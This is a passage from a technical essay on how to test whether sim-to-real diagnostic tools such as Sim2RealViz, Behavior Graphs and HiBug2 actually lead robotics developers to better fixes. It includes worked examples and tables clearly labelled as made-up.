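Jaunet and colleagues used Blender, a 3D modelling program, to remove objects from two of the red areas. They generated 60,000 new images, trained a new dataAug network and remade the heat-map for the first drive. The strongest differences were then spread more evenly over the building. They concluded that the network now represented the simulated and real versions of the edited areas more similarly.

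The colours cannot establish this, because the tool rescales each map to its own values. The table gives an example with three areas, where each value is divided by the largest value on its map.

| Map | Edited area | Second area | Third area | Average distance | Rescaled values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4.7 | 1, 0.2, 0.2 |
| After, if the edited area improved | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1, 1, 1 |
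| After, if the other areas got worse | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1, 1, 1 |

The last two maps would look identical, although the distance in the edited area fell by more than half in one case and did not change in the other.

Even a real drop in feature distance might not come from retraining. The distance also depends on the simulated image, and removing the bicycle makes that image look more like the real one, so the heat where the bicycle was could fade even with the old network. Making the map with the old network and the edited images would show how much of the change comes from the images alone.

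The paper gives no localisation error before or after the simulator edit. Its closing remarks mention more robust localisation from modifying the simulator or applying filters, but the only figure it reports for either is the 1.5% from the brightness filter. Jaunet describes both case studies again in his thesis, but gives no localisation error for the edited simulator there either. So the experiment shows that the edit changed the map, but not that the robot localised better.

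The figure caption gives the fire extinguisher as an example of the objects that the team removed, but the text describes it as badly rendered, not as missing from the real office. If it still hangs on the real wall, the edit deleted a poor copy of a real object, and the more obvious repair would have been to model it better.

### Testing the bicycle without retraining

Before retraining, which takes hours, a developer can test whether the missing bicycle affects the existing network. The quickest way is to render the same views in the simulator with and without the bicycle. Everything else stays identical, and the images have none of the artificial edges that a patch swap leaves. If the network's error barely changes, the missing bicycle is a poor explanation for an error of several metres.

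The network may respond differently to real images, so the developer can also put a real bicycle back where it stood during the scan. The robot stops at, say, 20 marks on the floor and takes one picture at each with the bicycle and one without it. Alternating the order keeps a gradual change in daylight from favouring one condition.

If the average error at those marks is 2.4 metres without the bicycle and 0.8 metres with it, the bicycle's absence accounts for 1.6 metres of the error. The same method would work for the closed door in the paper's opening example, because someone could open and close it.

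### Testing the effect of retraining

A network that loses its position when the bicycle is missing may still not improve after retraining on images without the bicycle. Testing this takes more work, because the new network differs from the old one in its random starting weights as well as its training images.

The developer should first write down a prediction that could prove wrong, for example that removing the bicycle from the simulator and retraining will reduce the average error by at least 0.3 metres on real images that show where the bicycle used to be. Choosing the images and the measure in advance prevents the developer from searching afterwards for a part of the building where the model happened to improve.

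The comparison needs three sets of training images: one from the original simulator, one from the simulator without the bicycle, and one from a simulator with a control edit. For the control, the developer corrects another object that has changed since the scan, appears in about as many images as the bicycle, and is not red on the heat-map. If both corrections help equally, updating the scan is useful, but the heat-map did not identify a more important object.

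The following made-up results show the average error in metres on images of the bicycle's old position. All three networks in each row use the same random seed.

| Seed | Original simulator | Bicycle removed | Control edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Average | 2.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

Removing the bicycle reduces the error by 0.6 metres on average, with a 95% interval of about 0.4 to 0.8 metres. The control edit reduces it by 0.1 metres, and its interval includes zero. Removing the bicycle therefore reduces the error by 0.5 metres more than the control edit does, with an interval of about 0.25 to 0.75 metres. These results would support the prediction, though the intervals account only for variation between training runs.

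Testing on an unseen drive guards against choosing an object because of something peculiar to the drive that produced the heat-map. Jaunet and colleagues had a second drive that they had used only to fine-tune a different network. They could have tested the edited simulator on it, provided the bicycle was absent during that drive too, though several new drives would be better.

The developer should also report the average error for the whole building. If only 3% of the images show the bicycle's old position, reducing the error on those images by 0.6 metres lowers the overall average by less than 2 cm. The explanation could be correct even if the repair makes little difference to the robot. The developer can also use the overall average to check whether the edit made the network worse elsewhere.

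Jaunet and colleagues needed about half an hour to generate 60,000 images. With the training time given earlier, three sets of images and 15 training runs would take roughly two to two and a half days on their single graphics card.

### Replaying commands to test the physics

Robots that move can also fail because the simulator gets their physics wrong. *Autonomous Embodied Agents* (2025) describes simulated robots in Habitat that learned to slide along walls by exploiting an imperfection in the simulator's physics. Real robots got stuck when they tried this.

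Replaying a real robot's commands in simulation, from the same starting state, can expose a fault in how the simulator models motion. The policy doesn't choose any actions during the replay, so differences between simulated and real images can't affect the result. For example, if both robots receive a command to drive into a wall at an angle, the simulated one may slide along it while the real one stops.

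According to Jaunet and colleagues, earlier research found that preventing this sliding in the simulator improved the real-world performance of navigation policies. The evidence that the edit was useful came from real robots rather than the look of a heat-map. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) also used real outcomes to adjust Habitat's settings. It ran the same navigation tests in simulation and on a LoCoBot, the kind of robot Jaunet and colleagues later used. With the settings from a 2019 competition, the correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18. The researchers then searched for settings that made simulated results more predictive of real ones.

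*RoboColiseum* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes command replay for a robot arm with seven joints. The tests used three kinds of motion because each reveals different faults. Moving a joint at constant speed mainly tests friction and damping. Moving it in a sine wave, so that it repeatedly speeds up and slows down, also tests how the arm responds to acceleration. Moving several joints together in a more complex pattern tests how the weight of each part affects the others.

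The table shows the typical difference between the simulated and real arms for two of the joints, calculated as the square root of the average squared difference.

| Motion | Joint 2, angle | Joint 2, torque | Joint 7, angle | Joint 7, torque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 0.34° | 0.63 N·m | 0.05° | 0.09 N·m |
| Sine wave | 1.00° | 2.24 N·m | 0.65° | 0.11 N·m |
| Several joints together | 0.85° | 1.44 N·m | 0.06° | 0.08 N·m |

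At joint 7, the sine wave produced an angle error more than 12 times as large as the constant-speed motions did, so a developer who replayed only constant-speed motions would have concluded that the joint was almost perfect. A one-degree error at joint 2 can matter for a grasp, because it shifts a gripper 70 cm from the joint by about 1.2 cm.

Yin and colleagues report torque, the turning force at each joint, because a strong controller can hide faulty physics. Their simulated controller calculates

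torque = K_p × (commanded angle − actual angle) − K_d × speed

where K_p and K_d set how strongly it corrects the angle and resists movement. K_p is 1,000 newton metres per radian. Suppose the real arm must hold a load of 5 newton metres that the simulator leaves out. With this setting, the load shifts the joint by only 0.005 radians, or 0.3 degrees. With K_p at 100, the shift would be 2.9 degrees. The missing load is the same in both cases, and the torque readings would show a difference of 5 newton metres either way.

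Replays that include objects are harder to interpret. Yin and colleagues let the simulated object move only through contact with the gripper, so a grasp can slip as it would in reality. If the simulated object follows a different path from the real one, the cause may be its friction, its shape, its starting position, the arm or the camera that tracked the real object. Yin and colleagues therefore treat the friction and damping values they fit to recordings as settings that make the simulator work, not as measurements of the object.

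A good fit also needs checking on recordings the developer did not use to make it. *Physical AI* warns that different combinations of motor strength, load and controller settings can produce almost the same movement. A simulator with the wrong combination may reproduce one recording well but fail at another speed or with a heavier object. Checking against a later part of the same recording is a weak test because the object, starting position and any calibration error are the same.

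### Repeating the replay

A single replay does not show how much the result varies by chance. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) notes that some driving simulators give different outcomes when developers repeat the same test. Real robots vary too, so if two real runs differ by 0.3 degrees, a difference of 0.4 degrees between simulation and reality is little evidence of a fault in the simulator.

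*DeepInsight II* (2026) pairs each simulated attempt with three attempts on the real robot. The researchers chose 25 movements before the hardware tests and used the same controller and measures in both settings. The real robot followed the intended movements less accurately than the simulated one, but its accelerations were lower. Someone who chose the measure after seeing the results could therefore make the simulator look either too easy or too harsh.

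In *Fail2Progress*, Huang, Alvina and colleagues (2025) automatically sort failures by cause, using a replay. Their robot predicts the result of each action in simple terms, such as whether an object will be inside a box. When the prediction is wrong, software rebuilds the scene in simulation and repeats the action. If the simulated result matches the real one, the method attributes the failure to the robot's prediction. If the results differ, it attributes the failure to the gap between simulation and reality.

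This is a sensible first step, but a poor reconstruction can lead to the wrong label. Suppose the software places a cup 2 cm too far from the edge of a table. The real cup falls and the simulated one does not, so the method labels the difference a simulation gap even if the simulator's physics is accurate. Repeating the simulation with slightly different cup positions would show whether such a small error changes the label.

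### Comparing sensors in the same state

The corresponding check for perception compares simulated and real sensor data with the robot in the same state. The robot stands still at a known position, so differences in how it moves cannot affect the comparison. A developer can point the depth camera at a flat wall from one, two and four metres away and compare its readings with the simulated ones. To check brightness and colour, the developer can compare real and simulated images of a plain grey card.

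Delays appear only when something moves. The developer can turn the robot back and forth, record the turning speed from the real and simulated sensors, and find the time shift d that minimises

Σ [y_real(t + d) − y_sim(t)]²

where y is the sensor reading. If the curves match after a shift of 0.1 seconds, the real reading probably arrives 0.1 seconds late. The robot itself may also have responded late, so the developer needs an independent record of the movement, such as a high-speed video.

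A fault can also be in the connection between the model and the robot. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) lists mismatched coordinate frames, command formats and controller frequencies among the sources of the gap between simulation and reality, and notes that accurate modelling and matching interfaces can often reduce these mismatches. Such faults can make a good policy useless. For example, if forward is positive in the simulator and negative on the robot, every correction in that direction makes the error larger.

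### The drone with flipped axes

In *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, Domberg and Schildbach (2025) found faults of this kind while moving a policy from simulation to a 600-gram drone. The drone had to fly to the corners of a one-metre square. Its policy was trained together with a world model, which predicts the next sensor readings.

During flight, the world model predicts the next 16 steps. The software waits for the real readings and calculates

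error = (1/16) Σ |predicted reading − actual reading|

for position, speed, acceleration and rotation along each axis. Plotting each prediction beside the actual reading makes some faults easy to recognise. If an axis is flipped, the two curves are mirror images. If a sensor is late, they have the same shape but one lags behind the other.

Domberg and Schildbach report that these errors quickly exposed flipped coordinate frames and mismatched control outputs. The plots also helped them diagnose and correct delays in the sensor readings and oscillations from the drone's built-in controller. Flipped axes are particularly easy to confirm. If the developer changes one sign in the software and flies again, the mirrored curves should match.

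The evidence for these repairs is incomplete because the paper does not report the errors before and after them. In the real flight it shows, most predictions follow the measurements closely, which suggests that the main faults were gone. But the vertical speed still lags behind its prediction, which Domberg and Schildbach attribute to the real drone climbing more slowly than the simulated one.

That explanation would be easy to test. If the real drone accelerates upwards at 2.5 metres per second squared and the simulated one at 5, the real drone would reach a climbing speed of 0.5 metres per second 0.1 seconds later than the simulated one, and a speed of 1 metre per second 0.2 seconds later. A sensor delay would be the same at both speeds.

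They also tested the method on faults they introduced themselves. In a simulated robot arm, they tripled the gear ratio of the elbow, so the joint turned further for the same command. The largest prediction error appeared in the elbow's turning speed, where the fault was. When they increased gravity by 50% for a simulated walking figure, errors appeared in several readings and did not point to a single part.

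An average error can hide a serious fault, so it helps to check each reading separately. Suppose 11 of 12 readings have an error of 0.1 and the twelfth, from a flipped axis, has an error of 1.0. The average is 0.175, which might be mistaken for ordinary noise. Domberg and Schildbach found that some changes did not stand out in the average error but were visible in individual readings. They also caution that a prediction error does not by itself identify its cause.

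## Whether developers make better decisions with these tools

A developer can test only a few suspected causes, because each test takes robot time, retraining or both. A useful tool should therefore help the developer choose a better fix, or reach the same fix sooner. Most evaluations measure something easier to assess, such as whether people like the tool.

Liking a tool, working faster, feeling confident and choosing a fix that works are four different outcomes. Suppose a developer enjoys using a coloured floor plan to find out why a network gets lost, and within five minutes is sure that a closed door is to blame, when the real cause is the depth camera. A survey would record the first three outcomes as successes, but the network would still get lost after retraining.

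### The evidence for Sim2RealViz

Jaunet and colleagues interviewed three robotics experts before designing Sim2RealViz, two of whom co-authored the paper and helped with the design. The interviews produced three tasks for the tool: comparing ways of transferring a model to the real world, finding the source of the gap between simulation and reality, and closing that gap. This is a sensible way to decide what to build, but the experts were describing their existing work, so their answers are not evidence that the tool improves it.

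The team then ran the case studies themselves, on a network they had trained and an office they had scanned. The paper reports no trial with outside users. A developer might have found the 1.5% gain from brightening the real images without any display, by trying a few brightness settings. The trials of Emblaze and the New York driving tool involved other experts, but they collected the experts' opinions and did not check their decisions.

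### How to build a behaviour graph

A trial in *Behavior Graphs* comes much closer to measuring decisions. The tool condenses many recorded rollouts of one policy, each marked as a success or a failure, into a single diagram.

For every moment of a rollout, the software takes the output of the policy's observation encoder, the part of the network that turns what the robot senses into a list of numbers. It averages these lists over short, sliding windows of time to reduce noise, then shortens them with UMAP, the method behind Sim2RealViz's embedding plot. K-means then sorts the windows into a chosen number of groups by assigning each window to the nearest group centre. The software treats each group as one behaviour, such as reaching for a bowl. Consecutive windows in the same group form one segment, so a rollout becomes a short sequence such as reach, grasp, lift, success. A vision-language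 model captions each group from sample frames.

The diagram has a node for each behaviour and arrows between them. The weight of the arrow from behaviour u to behaviour v is

w(u → v) = count(u → v) / Σ count(u → v′)

where the sum runs over everything that follows u. If a grasp leads to a lift 40 times and to a dropped object 10 times, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. A larger node means that more rollouts included the behaviour, and its colour runs from red to green with the share of those rollouts that succeeded. Clicking on a node opens the videos at the moment the behaviour begins.

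Developers can multiply the weights along a path to estimate how often the policy follows it, but this works only if the next behaviour depends solely on the current one. Suppose 50 rollouts grasp a cup from the left, lift it and succeed, while 50 grasp it from the right, lift it and fail. Both arrows leaving "lift" have a weight of 0.5, so the estimate for left grasp, lift and success is 0.5 × 1 × 0.5, or 25%, although half the rollouts took that path. Developers could still spot the problem from the colours of the two grasp nodes. A tree that keeps different histories separate avoids the error, but it grows with the number of different sequences.

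### A trial with prepared fixes

Eighteen participants reviewed 60 rollouts for each of three tasks on a real robot arm and chose which demonstrations to collect next. The training data for the table-setting task lacked one position of a milk carton. The tray task needed precise grasps, and failures were slightly more common when the bowl was on the bottom shelf. The cooking task had many steps, which makes it tiring to review on video.

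Each participant used the graph for one of the first two tasks and a video browser for the other. The browser showed six rollouts at a time from two cameras and could filter them by success or failure. For the last task, participants could choose either, and 16 of the 18 chose the graph.

The researchers had already collected 30 extra demonstrations for every option, retrained the policy on each set and measured the results over 60 attempts. They could therefore score each decision by its regret:

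regret = success rate of the best option − success rate of the chosen option

The table gives the difference between the two displays, adjusted for task, order and experience. Participants gave the ratings on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Graph minus videos | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived time demand | −26.1 | −38.4 to −14.0 |
| Perceived effort | −22.9 | −37.7 to −7.8 |
| Confidence in the choice | +2.5 | −9.8 to +15.5 |
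| Regret, in percentage points | +0.9 | −6.1 to +8.5 |

Participants found the graph easier, rating effort 37.6% lower and time demand 40.3% lower. The paper also describes the analysis as faster, but it doesn't report how long participants took, and people can feel less hurried without finishing sooner.

The result for regret is much less certain. A positive difference means worse choices with the graph, so the interval includes both an 8.5-point loss in success and a 6.1-point gain. For a policy that fails 30% of the time, 8.5 points is more than a quarter of its failures. The researchers conclude that the graph loses negligible information compared with video. To support that, they would need to name the largest loss they would accept and show that the whole interval lies below it. Narrowing the interval to 3 points either side would take about 107 participants, assuming its width is inversely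 proportional to the square root of the number of participants.

More participants would not remove the error in the measured success rates. Suppose four options all have a true success rate of 70%. Over 60 attempts, each measured rate has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest of the four will on average be about 6 points above a typical one. Someone choosing at random would have an average regret of about 6 points, even though the choice made no difference. The average regret with the graph was 7.9 points, and some of that may be this kind of noise. Measuring the apparently best option again on new attempts would remove the bias.

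### When extra data made no difference

In the table-setting task, the policy improved only with extra demonstrations of the missing carton position. In the tray task, extra demonstrations with the bowl on the bottom shelf helped. In the cooking task, none of the extra demonstrations made a significant difference.

Cooking is the task where a compact diagram should have the greatest advantage over hours of video, but none of the available options would have produced a measurable gain, even with a perfect diagnosis. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether the graph helps with long tasks. The cooking decision would have been more informative if the options had included collecting nothing or collecting demonstrations of several steps at once.

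Participants made similar choices with both displays, but the trial does not show whether they needed either one. A table of success rates by carton position might have been enough to find the missing position. The retrained policies could also be used to calculate the regret of a random choice, which would show how much participants gained from looking at the rollouts.

### Readable graphs and accurate segments

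The researchers found that UMAP gave the most readable graphs, but it did not give the most accurate segments when they started from the policy's own representations. They measured accuracy by comparing the software's segments with stages of the task, whose boundaries they marked wherever the gripper opened or closed. A segment counted as correct if it overlapped a real stage for at least 75% of the total time the two covered. A segment from second 2 to second 6 would not match a stage from second 3 to second 7, because they overlap for 3 of the 5 seconds they cover, or 60%.

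The table gives F1 scores for the segments, where 1 is perfect. PCA is an older method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and DINOv3 is a general-purpose image model.

| Source of the representations | No reduction | PCA | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy | 0.264 | 0.254 | 0.160 |
| The robot's own position sensors | 0.093 | 0.120 | 0.182 |
| DINOv3 | 0.088 | 0.082 | 0.169 |

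With the policy's representations, UMAP lowered the score from 0.264 to 0.160. This difference is uncertain, because the scores come from three datasets and the score without UMAP had a standard deviation of 0.108 across them. Gripper movements also mark the stages of a task imperfectly. In the tray task, the robot slides the tray without grasping it, so a reference based on gripper movements may miss the end of that stage. Still, a graph that people find easy to read may divide the rollouts in the wrong places, and the trial did not compare decisions made with different versions of the graph.

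A separate test used the graph to estimate how far a rollout had progressed. Across 43 datasets, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.945 with the true order of events, compared with 0.769 for a small neural network using the same representations. The graph was weaker at telling successes from failures, which matters more to a developer choosing new demonstrations. It scored 0.802 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5, slightly below the 0.824 of Robometer, a specialised progress estimator.

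### Ratings of heat-maps

Many studies of heat-maps collect only ratings. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) asked 65 graduate students with computer vision experience to judge heat-maps from three versions of an image classifier. The first had ordinary training, the second had adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network, and the third had adversarial training and also smoothed its internal feature maps. The students did not know which version had produced each heat-map.

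Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that they trusted the model's classification, and later chose the clearest of three heat-maps. The table shows their answers alongside the accuracy of each version of the model on two standard datasets of small images.

| Version | Trust | Chosen as clearest | Accuracy, clothing images | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.02 | 15% | 89.9% | 90.9% |
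| Adversarial training | 3.08 | 27% | 79.9% | 80.5% |
| Adversarial training with smoothing | 3.14 | 58% | 80.3% | 80.8% |

The students placed the least trust in the most accurate version. Their ratings could still be right, because the other two versions do far better on images altered to mislead them. On altered clothing images, accuracy rose from 9.5% with ordinary training to 66.8% with smoothing. But the students could not have learned either fact from a heat-map. They were probably judging the maps by how tidy they looked, since many described the ones from ordinary training as too noisy.

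Studies give better evidence when they ask participants a question with a right answer. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues, 2026) studied heat-maps that are supposed to mark a named object but sometimes highlight a different one, such as a dog when the name is "cat". Its remedy removes what the name has in common with related names before the software draws the map. The researchers showed 200 people heat-maps for photographs with at least two objects and asked which object the model was focusing on. The choices were two objects or "none of them". Participants reported their confidence before seeing the correct answer and their trust in the heat-map afterwards.

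Accuracy, confidence and trust all rose with the new method. The gain in accuracy shows that people could read the maps better, which ratings alone could not have shown. But the correct answer was the name the researchers had given the software, so the task did not involve finding out why a model had made a mistake.

### Predicting errors and finding faults

Predicting what a model will do is closer to a developer's work. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), people without expertise in AI predicted a classifier's results significantly better when they could see heat-maps, but they were still right only 60.7% of the time. Seeing the heat-maps did not change their confidence. The researchers also judged heat-maps nearly useless for images in which the classifier had missed the object, which are the cases a developer most needs to understand.

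*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) revisits an earlier trial in which people used heat-maps to look for four kinds of fault in a dog-breed classifier. The researchers trained a neural network to stand in for the user and spot photographs with the wrong breed label. It was right more than 95% of the time when given the classifier's prediction, but only 50 to 65% of the time when given heat-maps.

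A classifier that identifies breeds accurately will usually disagree with a wrong label, so its prediction alone can reveal the error. A simulated user cannot show how people would behave, and in the planted-cue experiments described earlier, a trained classifier did find useful information in heat-maps. The result still shows why a trial needs a group that sees only the model's predictions. If researchers compare heat-maps with no information at all, they may credit the heat-maps with information that the predictions already provide.

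### Descriptions of error groups

Other tools automatically sort a model's errors into groups and leave people to work out what each group has in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether these tools help people form correct hypotheses. Earlier studies had usually assumed that people's descriptions of the groups were correct.

Almost any handful of images has something in common, so a pattern among a model's failures may not explain them. Suppose a developer sees ten misclassified photographs, seven of them taken in snow, and concludes that the model fails in snow. If new photographs show an error rate of 21% in snow and 20% elsewhere, the tool has led the developer to a convincing but useless hypothesis. Different people can also describe the same group of images in very different ways, according to work by Johnson and colleagues cited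 in *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025).

HiBug2 avoids part of this problem by describing the images before it groups them. A multimodal model tags each image with properties of the main object, the background and the image as a whole, such as "white", "sitting" or "blurred". The software then searches for combinations of tags on which the model being tested does badly, ignoring any with fewer than ten images. In the main tests, it reported combinations on which performance was more than 20 points below average. For one classifier of five kinds of bear, it found 1,086 such groups, too many for a person to examine individually.

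Four practitioners compared HiBug2 with HiBug, an earlier tool by two of the same researchers. All four preferred HiBug2 on each of four criteria, including how useful the groups would be for repairing the model. Four people answering at random would all choose the same tool on a given criterion one time in eight. The 16 answers are not independent, because someone who likes a tool overall will tend to rate everything about it highly. The participants also did not retrain a model, so they were predicting whether the groups would lead to improvements.

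### Repairs without a person

Chen and colleagues measured repairs in a separate, automated test. Each tool selected new training images that matched the worst-performing groups, and a control selected images at random. The scores range from 0 to 1 and are averages over five runs.

| Task | Before | Random images | HiBug | HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bears | 0.780 | 0.817 | 0.832 | 0.839 |
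| Locating body joints | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.831 | 0.839 |
| Detecting road users | 0.651 | 0.655 | 0.673 | 0.683 |

For bears, random images produced nearly two-thirds of the improvement. Without the random-image control, the whole improvement would have seemed to come from the error groups. HiBug2 beat HiBug by 0.7 percentage points on a test set of 250 images, or fewer than two images per run. The evidence for choosing images by error group is stronger in road-user detection, where random images added 0.4 points and HiBug2 added 3.2.

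Repairing one group can also harm others. In another test, the team fine-tuned the bear classifier on 20 images of white, sitting teddy bears. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 87.5% on that group, and from 84.0% to 86.2% on error groups that shared one of the tags. On error groups that shared neither tag, it fell from 82.9% to 79.1%, a drop that a developer who checked only the teddy bears would miss. If those three kinds of image made up 2%, 28% and 70% of the images the classifier received in use, its overall accuracy would fall by about 1.3 points.

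These tests show that software can use error groups to guide its choice of training data, but they don't show what a developer would do with a list of a thousand groups.

### Judging a tool by its fixes

The trial in *Behavior Graphs* is a good model for testing other tools, because the researchers prepared every fix in advance and knew the result of each choice. A team could do the same for Sim2RealViz by training four new localisation networks, each with a different change to the simulated images, and measuring their errors on a new drive. Developers who had not helped build the tool would then diagnose the original network. Half would use Sim2RealViz, and the others would use scores, video and a manual search of the simulator, as the experts in the interviews already did.

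The following made-up results are for 20 developers in each group.

| Change to the simulated images | Reduction in average real error | Chosen with scores and video | Chosen with Sim2RealViz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and close doors at random | 0.6 m | 8 | 14 |
| Vary the brightness | 0.2 m | 4 | 2 |
| Add depth noise | 0.1 m | 4 | 2 |
| Remove the bicycle | 0.1 m | 4 | 2 |

A random choice would reduce the error by 0.25 metres on average. Developers reduce it by 0.32 metres with scores and video, and by 0.46 metres with Sim2RealViz. The tool's benefit is the difference of 0.14 metres, with a 95% interval from about −0.01 to 0.29. With 40 people making one choice each, even a large improvement in decisions is hard to confirm. Asking every developer to diagnose several networks with different faults would provide more data and show whether the tool helps with faults other than closed doors.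 For some of those networks, none of the options should be a good fix, to test whether developers recognise this.

The team should also ask each developer how likely the chosen fix is to work. If developers say 90% on average but only half the fixes work, they are overconfident. A tool that makes them more overconfident could lead them to skip the tests that would show a fix doesn't work.

A tool can still be worth using if it leads developers to the same fixes as watching video, in half the time. To show this, the team would have to time the work and decide beforehand how much worse the fixes could be and still count as equally good.
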